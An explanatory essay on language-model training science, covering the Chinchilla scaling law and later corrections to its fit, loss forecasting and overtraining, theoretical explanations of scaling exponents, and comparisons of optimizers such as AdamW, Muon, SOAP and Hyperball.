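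The outlying exponent came from a fitting error. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the losses of 240 runs from the colors of the dots in a published figure, refitted the formula and got an exponent of 0.51. The original team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. The program also produced a confidence interval so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) rechecked the same figure and confirmed an exponent of about 0.50, with a confidence interval over forty times wider than reported.

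| Fit | $E$ | $A$ | $\alpha$ | $B$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

### Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind tested the law by comparing its largest model, Gopher, with a new model, Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times the data. The next table shows the formula's prediction for each.

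| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute, $6ND$ | $5.04 \times 10^{23}$ | $5.88 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Penalty for finite model (corrected fit) | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Penalty for finite data (corrected fit) | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss (corrected fit) | 2.000 | 1.974 |
| Predicted loss (original fit) | 1.967 | 1.921 |

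(Hoffmann and colleagues treat the two budgets as equal. The approximation $6ND$ makes Chinchilla's 17% larger.)

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from having too little data. Chinchilla's penalties for limited model size and limited data are nearly equal. The corrected fit puts the best split for Chinchilla's budget at 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, which is close to what DeepMind used. The original fit would have put it at 41 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, so DeepMind did well to rely mainly on the other two methods.

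According to the corrected fit, a developer who split compute well between model size and data could have matched Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute, a compute-equivalent gain of about 2 (about 3 under the original fit). The gain is much larger when the target is Chinchilla's loss. A developer who kept to 300 billion tokens and matched Chinchilla by enlarging the model would have needed about 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute.

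Chinchilla beat Gopher by a wide margin. It scored 67.6% against 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and 65.1% against 54.4% on 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a varied collection. It also needs about a quarter as much compute as Gopher to generate each token.

The comparison was imperfect because DeepMind also switched from Adam to AdamW, changed the tokenizer slightly, adjusted the data mix and stored some optimizer values at higher precision. These changes probably account for part of the improvement. Hoffmann and colleagues also acknowledge that they had only two comparable runs at this scale.

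### How the first law went wrong

Two years earlier, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) had estimated that, for a compute budget $C$, the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$ and the amount of data as only $C^{0.27}$. By this estimate, a developer with 100 times the compute would train a model 29 times larger on 3.5 times as much data.

This law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher had 280 billion, and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but all three trained on about 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing trained on 270 billion tokens and used about 70% more compute than Gopher. For text of the same kind, the corrected fit predicts that its loss would be only 0.005 lower than Gopher's.

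Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their results and those of Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule, but later experiments found that the schedule explained little of it. Their explanation was reasonable because Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so a run they measured partway through had not yet benefited from a falling learning rate.

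*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the difference between the two laws to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They left out the embeddings, which make up a large share of a small model (about 31% of the weights in GPT-2 small) but a negligible share of a big one (about 0.4% in Chinchilla). As a small model grows, its non-embedding parameters grow faster than its total, so counting only those overstates how fast model size should grow with compute. Kaplan and colleagues studied models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, the range where this distortion is greatest. When Pearce and Song used Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla formula to simulate a study with the same model sizes and counting method, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78 for the growth of model size with compute.

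In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the original setup and then corrected one thing at a time, in over 900 training runs. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text.

| Setup, each row adding a change | Exponent for model size | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
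| Kaplan and colleagues' setup | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the output layer | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

Kaplan and colleagues used a warm-up of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, in every run. For the smallest models, that was longer than an entire ideal run. These models needed extra data just to finish the warm-up, so the best amount of data looked too high at small budgets and then seemed to grow slowly as budgets increased. The last correction addresses a similar problem with small models, which got only a few hundred updates when trained with a batch size suited to large ones.

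In the reproduction, the wrong power law still explained 99.9% of the variation in the best model size. Researchers could not have told from the curve that the small models were badly trained, and extrapolating from badly trained models gives bad recommendations. This is another reason to want reliable rules for hyperparameters, such as muP.

### Predicting the loss of a large run

A scaling law fitted to small runs can also forecast the loss of a larger one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting $L(C) = aC^b + c$ to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict GPT-4's final loss on an internal codebase. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any partial results, and it was very accurate. Developers cannot afford many runs of this size, so a forecast also gives them an expected loss to check the run against.

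In a more recent and more open example, the team behind Marin, a project to develop open models, registered a forecast before training a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The team based the forecast on runs that used at least 300 times less compute. Marin's *About Delphi* reports an error of under 0.2%.

Despite forecasts like these, extrapolation can be unreliable. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the usual formula to four sets of published training runs, then looked for other constants that fitted each set at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Better software for fitting would remove only part of this ambiguity. On a synthetic example, two fits that were both within 1% of the best possible one still gave estimates that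 differed by a factor of 75.

The factors are large partly because loss falls so slowly as compute grows. At Chinchilla's scale, an error of 0.01 in the predicted loss corresponds to an error of about 40% in compute. A forecast can therefore predict loss very accurately and still be a poor guide to which of two methods will be more efficient. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a literature survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when based on small models.

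### Why developers now use far more data

Training a model on twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. That budget excludes the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which is about two operations per parameter for each token.

Under the corrected fit, a model with 30 billion parameters needs about 5 trillion training tokens, or 166 per parameter, to match Chinchilla's loss. Training it takes 53% more compute than training Chinchilla. The smaller model then saves $8 \times 10^{10}$ operations on each token it processes, so its total compute, including training, falls below Chinchilla's after about 3.9 trillion tokens of use. According to the formula, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could never reach that loss, however much data it had.

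Developers often train models on far more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio recommends. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) collected parameter and token counts for 257 base models. Among conventional models, the median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter for those below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 for those between 10 and 100 billion. Even the last figure is about ten times the Chinchilla ratio. Alibaba's small Qwen2-0.5B model is an extreme case. It was trained on 12 trillion tokens, which *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) puts at about 1,200 times the Chinchilla recommendation.

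*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that reasoning methods that sample many answers to each question strengthen the case for small models, because they multiply the compute used per question. The limited supply of useful text weakens that case. Text quality also matters. In a 2024 study by Bi and colleagues, cited by Besiroglu and colleagues, better data lowered the optimal number of tokens per parameter.

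All of this is consistent with the scaling law. The calculation for the 30-billion-parameter model uses the same formula with a different objective, although its 5 trillion tokens are about ten times as many as in the largest runs that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted.

### Explaining the exponents

Scaling laws are a form of knowledge about training, but a shallow one, because they are curves fitted to data. Simon and colleagues compare them to Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Hooke's law of springs, which are also simple regularities found by measurement. A developer can use a scaling law to choose a model size without knowing why loss falls as it does, just as Kepler could predict a planet's position without knowing about gravity.

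The comparison is slightly too favorable to scaling laws, since their constants change with the data and the training setup. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that some of their constants depended on the tokenizer and had no fundamental meaning. But the law does more than summarize past runs, because it correctly predicted that a change nobody had tried at that scale would help. It still gives little indication of when it will fail.

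No theory yet predicts the exponents across realistic settings before anyone trains a series of models, but there has been progress. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derive the exponent for data from two properties of text. First, the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance $n$ between them, roughly as $n^{-\kappa}$. Second, the uncertainty about the next token approaches its minimum as $n^{-\gamma}$ when the model uses $n$ tokens of context.

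With $D$ tokens of data, random noise in the measured correlations is about $1/\sqrt{D}$, so a model can only learn from correlations stronger than that. This limits the useful context to a length of about $D^{1/(2\kappa)}$. If the model quickly learns to use everything within that length, its loss above the minimum falls as

$$L - L_\infty \sim D^{-\gamma/(2\kappa)}$$

TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, has measured values of $\gamma = 0.325$ and $\kappa = 0.88$, which give a predicted exponent of 0.185. The predicted exponent for a set of Wikipedia articles is 0.141. Both predictions agreed well with the losses of small transformers trained on the same text.

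The result is impressive because no constant was adjusted to fit the loss curves. Estimating $\gamma$ still required trained models, since counting long passages directly would take far too much text. The experiments also covered useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens, and the theory applies when data is the only constraint. It is unknown whether the theory holds for trillions of tokens.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) addresses model size instead. It starts from superposition, the idea in mechanistic interpretability that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. GPT-2 small, for example, has to distinguish about 50,000 tokens in a space of 768 dimensions. Researchers at Anthropic had studied superposition in a toy network that compresses a long list of features into a short one and then tries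 to recover the original list. Liu and colleagues adapted this network to see how its error depends on its width $m$.

Weight decay controlled the amount of superposition. With strong weight decay, the network represented the most common features separately and ignored the rest. Its loss was then the total frequency of the ignored features, and it followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. With a term that pushed each feature's weights toward a fixed length instead of weight decay, the network represented nearly all the features, and the loss came from interference between overlapping directions. In a network of width $m$, the squared overlap between many well-spread directions is about $1/m$, so the loss fell as $1/m$ for a wide range of feature frequencies.

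The same pattern appears in real models. In four families of open models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the overlaps in the output matrix shrank roughly as $1/m$, and the size-dependent part of the loss fell with an exponent of $0.91 \pm 0.04$. The exponent inferred for Chinchilla's family was 0.88.

These numbers are close to 1, but they do not establish the mechanism. The toy network has no attention and does not predict text, and real models usually get deeper as they get wider, so depth could account for some of the improvement. Liu and colleagues also did not study scaling with data, and they cannot yet predict the exponent for total parameters. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) derive exact laws for the effect of limited width, but their model predicts each token from the previous one alone. They say first-principles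 explanations are still limited even in simple settings.

Superposition is still a good example of the two kinds of research helping each other. Liu and colleagues suggest that training methods that encourage superposition could let smaller models match larger ones, but they did not test this on language models. If it works, interpretability research will deserve part of the credit, though for a general idea about how networks represent features rather than for knowledge of a particular circuit.

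### Abilities that the loss does not reveal

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a model can improve on average while getting worse at a particular task. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four of MMLU's subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

Forecasts of specific abilities have had mixed success. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a programming test from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute, but it had to exclude the 15 hardest problems and overestimated the success rate on the easiest group. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that forecasts of the success rate on one benchmark were useful only when the largest model used to make them had at least about a hundredth of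 the target model's compute.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores from scale to the probability that a model gives to the wrong options. The loss depends only on the probability of the right answer, but the score also depends on whether any wrong option has a higher probability.

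Even an accurate forecast of a model's score would not explain how the model achieves it. A developer could predict GPT-2 small's loss to three decimal places without learning that it has name-mover heads or induction heads, and could not use the formula to add or remove such a mechanism.

### Credit for the Chinchilla correction

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their curves to models of at most about 16 billion parameters and then trained Chinchilla to test the prediction, so the knowledge came before the capability gain. The gain should be credited to theory of training rather than knowledge of trained circuits, because they needed only parameter counts, token counts and losses.

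It is less clear how much the new law added to what developers would have done anyway. Some of the gain came from reversing the harm done by the previous law. Kaplan and colleagues remarked in 2020 that, because of hardware constraints, researchers typically trained smaller models for longer than their law recommended, so without that law the models of 2020 and 2021 might have been better balanced between size and data. Even without the new law, the cost of running large models would have pushed developers toward smaller ones trained on more data. The new law probably brought this change forward, perhaps by a year or two, and saved a good deal of compute in the meantime.

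The gain persisted at large scale, since Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and outperformed a model more than seven times its size. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has held up less well as a rule for choosing model size and data. Developers still fit scaling laws to small runs and extrapolate, which lets them compare plans for a large model without training each one.

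## Optimizer analysis: Muon, weight decay and Hyperball

Once a developer has chosen a model's size and data, the optimizer largely determines how fast the loss falls. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models. Researchers have proposed many replacements, often claiming savings of 30 to 50% in training compute, but developers have adopted almost none of them. The main exception is Muon, which appeared in 2024 and came from a theoretical idea combined with a lot of trial and error. Hyperball, a 2026 modification that works with either AdamW or Muon, came more directly from theory.

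### AdamW and Muon step by step

AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight $w$, one of its gradient $g$ and one of the gradient's square:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2$$

It then updates the weight by

$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w - \frac{\eta\, m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The average $m$ is the momentum, which smooths out noise between batches. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ makes every weight move by roughly $\eta$, as in the muP derivation, and the factor $1-\eta\lambda$ is weight decay. AdamW does all this for each weight separately and ignores the fact that most weights belong to matrices.

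Muon works on whole matrices. The singular value decomposition $USV^\top$ of a matrix pairs input directions with output directions and gives each pair a strength, called its singular value. In a gradient matrix, a large singular value marks a pair of directions to which the loss is very sensitive. Muon accumulates momentum as AdamW does, but treats it as a matrix $M$. It then replaces all of $M$'s singular values with approximately one, which turns $M = USV^\top$ into approximately $UV^\top$, multiplies the result by a learning rate, and subtracts it from the weights.

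Suppose the momentum of a two-by-two weight matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.4\\ 0.4 & 0.5\end{pmatrix} = 0.9\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + 0.1\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values are 0.9, for inputs that rise and fall together, and 0.1, for inputs that move in opposite directions. Plain gradient descent would change the response to the common pattern nine times as much as the response to the opposite one. Adam's first step would be even more lopsided. All four entries are positive, so they would all move by the same amount, and the response to the opposite pattern would not change at all. Muon replaces both 0.9 and 0.1 by one, which gives the identity matrix:

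$$\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Computing singular values exactly is slow on the chips that train large models, so Muon uses the Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication. It divides $M$ by the square root of the sum of its squared entries to get $X$, then repeats

$$X \leftarrow aX + b\,(XX^\top)X + c\,(XX^\top)^2X$$

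Each repetition leaves the directions unchanged and replaces each singular value $s$ with $as + bs^3 + cs^5$. With Muon's usual constants, $a = 3.4445$, $b = -4.7750$ and $c = 2.0315$, the two singular values in the example change as follows.

| Repetition | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common pattern | 0.99 | 0.71 | 1.11 | 0.71 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| Opposite pattern | 0.11 | 0.37 | 1.05 | 0.68 | 1.13 | 0.75 |

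They never settle at one, but after five repetitions they are nearly equal, and in practice that is good enough.

### Steepest descent under the spectral norm

Muon has a neat theoretical interpretation. Suppose a developer limits the size of an update and wants the largest immediate drop in the loss. The best update depends on how one measures size. If size means the square root of the sum of squared entries, the best direction is the gradient itself, and if it means the largest single entry, the best choice is to move every weight by the same amount, much as Adam does. Essential AI's *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) presents Muon as the answer when size means the spectral norm, the measure of maximum stretch that Yang and colleagues used in their version of the muP rules:

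$$\underset{\|\Delta W\|\,\le\,\eta}{\arg\min}\ \operatorname{tr}(G^\top \Delta W) = -\eta\, UV^\top$$

If $M$ is the gradient and $\eta = 1$ in the example, Muon's update lowers the loss by 1.0 to first order, compared with 0.91 for the gradient scaled down to the same spectral norm and 0.90 for Adam's update. Limiting the update's spectral norm is a natural choice for a layer because it bounds how much the layer's output can change for any input of a given length.

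Muon descends from Shampoo, a 2018 optimizer that updates the weights with $L^{-1/4}\,G\,R^{-1/4}$. Here $L$ and $R$ are running averages of $GG^\top$ and $G^\top G$, which record how the gradients of different rows and columns vary together. *What really matters in matrix-whitening optimizers?* shows that without the averaging, this update is $UV^\top$, as in Muon, because each of the two factors divides a singular value $s$ by $\sqrt{s}$, which leaves one. SOAP, a later descendant of Shampoo, runs Adam in a coordinate system taken from $L$ and $R$ and needs much more memory than AdamW. Muon needs less memory than AdamW because it stores only the momentum.

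### How theory and a public contest produced Muon

Researchers tried orthogonalized updates long before Muon. Carlson and colleagues used them in 2015 for older kinds of networks. Tuddenham and colleagues tried them on deep networks in 2022, but their method performed worse than well-tuned gradient descent with momentum and attracted little attention. In 2024 Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse showed that Shampoo without averaging is steepest descent under the spectral norm, and suggested the Newton–Schulz iteration as a fast way to compute the update.

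Keller Jordan turned these ideas into Muon that autumn while competing in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 in the least time. Switching from AdamW to Muon improved the record by 35%, and the next twelve records, set by seven people, all used Muon. This is better evidence than a typical paper's comparison with AdamW, because AdamW's steps are faster and anyone who could tune it to learn as much per step as Muon could have taken the record.

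Many of Muon's details came from experiments. Jordan found the constants of the orthogonalization iteration by an ad hoc search, after noticing that singular values anywhere between about 0.7 and 1.3 did no harm. Applying momentum before orthogonalization worked better than applying it afterwards, which was the order Tuddenham and colleagues had used. The embeddings and the output layer did better with AdamW. Theory gave a reason to treat the embeddings differently, but not the output layer.

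PyTorch, a standard library for training neural networks, now includes Muon with a choice of three rules for scaling the update to the shape of the matrix. The default follows Jordan's code, and another comes from the company Moonshot AI. The third is Bernstein's, derived from a condition on the spectral norm, and it is almost the same as Jordan's rule, which came from experiment.

### How Muon's measured advantage shrank

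Muon's first large test came in early 2025, when Moonshot AI trained Moonlight on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonlight uses 3 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot added weight decay to Muon and rescaled its updates to match the size of AdamW's. The entries of an orthogonalized 4,096-by-4,096 matrix have a typical size of 1/64, compared with about 0.2 for an AdamW update, so Moonshot multiplied them by 12.8. Developers could then reuse AdamW's learning rate. Cesista, who contributed to Muon's development, puts the resulting gain in compute efficiency at up to a factor of 2.

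Essential AI made more modest claims in May 2025. It trained models with 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters, and at each size AdamW needed about 2 billion more tokens than Muon to reach a loss of 3.2. That saving is a much larger share of a short run than of a long one. Essential AI also trained a 500-million-parameter model with 13 batch sizes, from 128,000 to 16 million tokens. Larger batches let developers spread the work over more chips and finish sooner, but beyond a certain size the model learns less from each token. Muon's relative advantage in tokens held up or grew as batches got larger, which gives developers more freedom to use extra compute to shorten training.

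*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, published in September 2025, is the most careful comparison. Wen, Hall and colleagues tested eleven optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 1 to 8 times the Chinchilla amount of data (about 20 tokens per parameter). For models of up to about 500 million parameters, they tuned each optimizer separately, changing one hyperparameter at a time until no change improved the results. They extrapolated the settings for the largest model.

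No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. AdamW needed about 1.3 times as many tokens as Muon and SOAP at small sizes, but only about 1.1 times as many at 1.2 billion parameters and 8 times the Chinchilla amount of data. Moonshot's scaling comparison had covered only the Chinchilla amount, where Muon does best. SOAP and Kron, another matrix-based optimizer, overtook Muon at 8 times that amount. Methods that treat each weight separately were barely better than AdamW after tuning.

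Wen, Hall and colleagues also traced many of the larger claims to poorly tuned baselines. Changing only the learning rate in a popular AdamW recipe, taken from GPT-3, made training twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters. No change of optimizer achieved as much, so a twofold speedup over the untuned recipe could come entirely from its poor learning rate. A comparison can also be unfair when both methods use the same settings, because similar optimizers can need very different ones. Lion, a relative of AdamW, works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1.

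Semenov and colleagues ran a similar comparison at about the same time and found that two refined versions of AdamW beat Muon. Wen, Hall and colleagues attribute most of the difference to batch size. Semenov and colleagues tuned most extensively with batches of at most 0.1 million tokens, where gradients are noisy and methods that average out noise do well. Wen, Hall and colleagues used batches of at least 0.4 million tokens, which is closer to what companies use to train large models.

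Muon's overhead per step also matters when its advantage is only 10%. The Newton–Schulz iteration would in theory have added only about 0.5% to the compute for Meta's Llama 3 405B, but *Dion* (2025) points out that this estimate assumes no duplicated work. Large training runs split each matrix across many chips, while orthogonalization needs the whole matrix. Existing implementations made many chips repeat the same calculation. At 1.2 billion parameters, an overhead of 5% would cancel about half of Muon's gain.

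### What weight decay does

The 1.2-billion-parameter result did not show why the advantage shrank. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, June 2026) proposed a remedy based on a theory of weight decay.

Modern transformers normalize their activations, so multiplying a weight matrix by a constant often has almost no effect on the output, and only the matrix's direction matters. (A matrix with a million entries can be treated as a vector in a million dimensions, so it has a length and a direction.) The traditional explanation of weight decay, that it keeps weights small and so discourages a model from fitting noise, therefore cannot be the main reason it helps these models. The useful measure of an update is how far it turns the matrix, which is roughly the update's length divided by the matrix's length.

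Let $R$ be the length of the weight matrix and $U$ the length of the optimizer's update before multiplication by the learning rate. If updates are mostly noise, they are nearly perpendicular to the weights, because two random directions in a space with so many dimensions almost always are. Pythagoras's theorem then gives

$$R_{t+1}^2 \approx (1-\eta\lambda)^2 R_t^2 + \eta^2 U^2$$

Weight decay shrinks the matrix in proportion to its length, and the updates lengthen it. The two effects balance when

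$$R \approx U\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}}, \qquad \text{turn per step} \approx \frac{\eta U}{R} \approx \sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$$

The learning rate and the weight decay affect the turn only through their product. Momentum makes successive updates resemble each other, which changes the constants but hardly affects the dependence on $\eta\lambda$ when that product is small. Kosson and colleagues used this balance to explain learning-rate transfer.

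Wen, Dang and colleagues tested the formulas by training one model with a learning rate of 0.002 and weight decay of 0.2, and another with 0.004 and 0.1. The product is 0.0004 in both cases, so both models should learn at the same speed, although the second model's weights should have twice the norm. The two loss curves almost coincided, and the measured attention matrices had about twice the norm in the second model.

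The theory also explains why training without weight decay can give a lower loss at first but a higher loss by the end. Without decay, the weight matrix keeps growing, so the same updates turn it less and less. With decay, the turns stay larger, which makes the loss fluctuate and raises it early in the run, but also makes training progress faster. Once the learning rate falls, the fluctuations shrink and the model trained with weight decay reaches a lower loss.

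### Setting the turn directly

If weight decay works by fixing the length of a matrix and hence how far each update turns it, a developer could simply set both. Hyperball does this. It records the initial length $R = \|W_0\|$ of each matrix, takes an update $u_t$ from AdamW or Muon, and computes

$$W_{t+1} = R\cdot\mathrm{Normalize}\big(W_t - \eta_t R\cdot\mathrm{Normalize}(u_t)\big)$$

where Normalize divides a matrix by its length. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix starts with a length of 64 under the usual initialization. With a learning rate of 0.01, Hyperball takes a step of length 0.64 in the direction of the optimizer's update, then rescales the result to 64. There is no weight decay to tune for these matrices, and the learning rate is simply the size of the turn.

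Ordinary weight decay controls the length much more loosely. With $\eta\lambda = 0.0004$, the length takes over a thousand steps to get most of the way to its balance point, which moves whenever the learning rate changes. Fixing the length need not limit what the network can compute, because the adjustable multipliers in the normalization layers can compensate.

On models with 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20 to 30% faster than AdamW, measured by the tokens AdamW would need to match it. Muon with ordinary weight decay was only about 10% faster. Hyperball therefore accounts for a gain of roughly 9 to 18%, and its advantage grew with the amount of training data. In a test with 8 billion parameters and 159 billion tokens, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. This comparison is less reliable because Wen, Dang and colleagues chose the settings for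 both runs by hand, and it does not separate Hyperball's contribution from Muon's.

The best learning rate also became more stable with Hyperball. Across models with 4 to 512 layers, it varied by a factor of about 3 with AdamW and 4 with Muon, but only 1.4 with Hyperball. Across widths from 128 to 2,048, the variation with Hyperball was also about 1.4. The learning rates tested were spaced by a factor of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.4$, so the best value moved by only one step. This second gain is similar to muP's, because developers can rely more on learning rates tuned on small models when they train larger ones.

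Results on a public benchmark support Hyperball less strongly. The benchmark, an offshoot of the NanoGPT speedrun, fixes the model and data and measures how many training steps are needed to reach a loss of about 3.28.

| Optimizer | Steps with weight decay | Steps with Hyperball |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 5,625 | 4,875 |
| Muon | 3,325 | 3,325 |
| NorMuon, a variant of Muon | 3,250 | 3,250 |

With Hyperball, AdamW needed 13% fewer steps, though the AdamW baseline was a single run. Muon needed just as many steps with Hyperball as without it, and its final loss was lower by less than 0.001. Contestants had already tuned weight decay for Muon on this small model, and careful tuning may provide most of Hyperball's benefit. That would fit the theory that weight decay and Hyperball control the same quantity. Hyperball would then be most useful at model sizes where such tuning takes too much compute.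 The fastest entry that Wen, Dang and colleagues list, a version of SOAP with Hyperball, took 3,125 steps. Prime Intellect, an AI company, has since reported 2,930 steps from a search by AI agents.

### Larger models and fine-tuning

*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, July 2026), from Nvidia, reports the largest detailed optimizer comparison so far, using two models. One has 30 billion parameters, uses 3 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. The other has 72 billion parameters, uses 8 billion for each token, and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. The AdamW runs used batches of 25 million tokens. The table gives average scores on several groups of tests.

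| | 30B: AdamW | 30B: Muon | 30B: Muon, double batch | 72B: AdamW | 72B: Muon, double batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| Coding | 62.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Mathematics | 79.7 | 82.5 | 81.6 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Common sense | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.3 |

Muon usually did better, but AdamW beat it on mathematics by more than three points in the larger model. The larger model's runs differed in batch size as well as optimizer, since only the Muon run started with small batches and gradually enlarged them. Khona and colleagues also matched the size of the updates across optimizers instead of tuning each one separately, which may have put one of them at a disadvantage. The clearest result is that Muon and SOAP kept learning efficiently from batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse as batches grew. A developer with enough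 chips can therefore use Muon or SOAP to finish a run sooner, even if they reduce compute only slightly.

SOAP at first failed at this scale. To save compute, its standard implementation updates its coordinate system only about every ten steps and leaves the current gradient out of each update. With large batches, the loss changed so fast early in training that the coordinates were out of date. A model with 621 million parameters recovered from the resulting spikes, but one with 8 billion diverged. Recomputing the coordinates at every step, using the current gradient, solved the problem. Khona and colleagues found the cause from gradients and losses, without needing to know what the models had learned.

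Muon's advantage in loss may not last through fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular use. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, trained nearly 600 models with 30 to 600 million parameters, then fine-tuned them about 29,000 times in total on four datasets. They measured how well the models learned the new material and how much they forgot. Muon gave lower loss than AdamW before fine-tuning at every amount of pretraining data. After fine-tuning, Muon's models were still better if they had seen little pretraining data, but worse than AdamW's if they had seen a lot.

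The crossover came sooner for larger models. On a set of mathematics questions, it fell from 320 training tokens per parameter for the smallest models to 10 for the largest. Developers routinely use hundreds of tokens per parameter, so if the trend continues, AdamW would be the better choice for many models that people will fine-tune. That is a big extrapolation, since the largest models tested had only 600 million parameters. Moonshot had found Muon about as good as AdamW for fine-tuning a public model, but that experiment compared optimizers for the fine-tuning itself.

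Li and colleagues suggest that the reversal is related to the gap between a model's score for the right answer and its scores for wrong ones, divided by the spread of the wrong answers' scores. A larger ratio should make an answer harder to disturb. In their language models, Muon gave the larger ratio when there was little data, and AdamW did when there was a lot. They also proved that in a simple memory model with enough facts to store, plain gradient descent gives a larger ratio than Muon after one update. The proof doesn't cover AdamW, and its agreement with the experiments may be partly luck.

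### The edge of stability and its practical value

Understanding training well does not always produce a better method. For example, the edge of stability, the tendency of sharpness to climb to about $2/\eta$ and stay there, is one of the best-understood phenomena in deep learning. Simon and colleagues credit Damian and colleagues with a quantitative account of how oscillations hold sharpness there. Cohen and colleagues showed in 2025 that a smooth descent with an added penalty on curvature describes the whole path of training, and their predictions closely match real networks. No one has yet explained why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

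It is hard to find a capability gain that came from this work. None of the practical benefits of theory that Simon and colleagues list depends on the edge of stability. One reason is that the theory is most complete for plain gradient descent on the full dataset, which nobody uses to train language models.

The threshold does not carry over directly to Muon either. It exists because gradient descent takes larger steps on steeper slopes. Without momentum, Muon takes steps of the same size however steep the slope is, so it would overshoot the bottom of a simple valley by a bounded amount at any curvature. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that nobody had previously checked whether language models trained with Muon operate at the edge of stability. The research may still be useful for diagnosing unstable runs or explaining why a learning rate transfers between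 models.

### Can theory take credit for optimizers it cannot rank?

Simon and colleagues themselves call it "fundamentally unclear" why some optimizers work better than others. It seems odd to credit theorists with Muon if they cannot explain why it outperforms AdamW.

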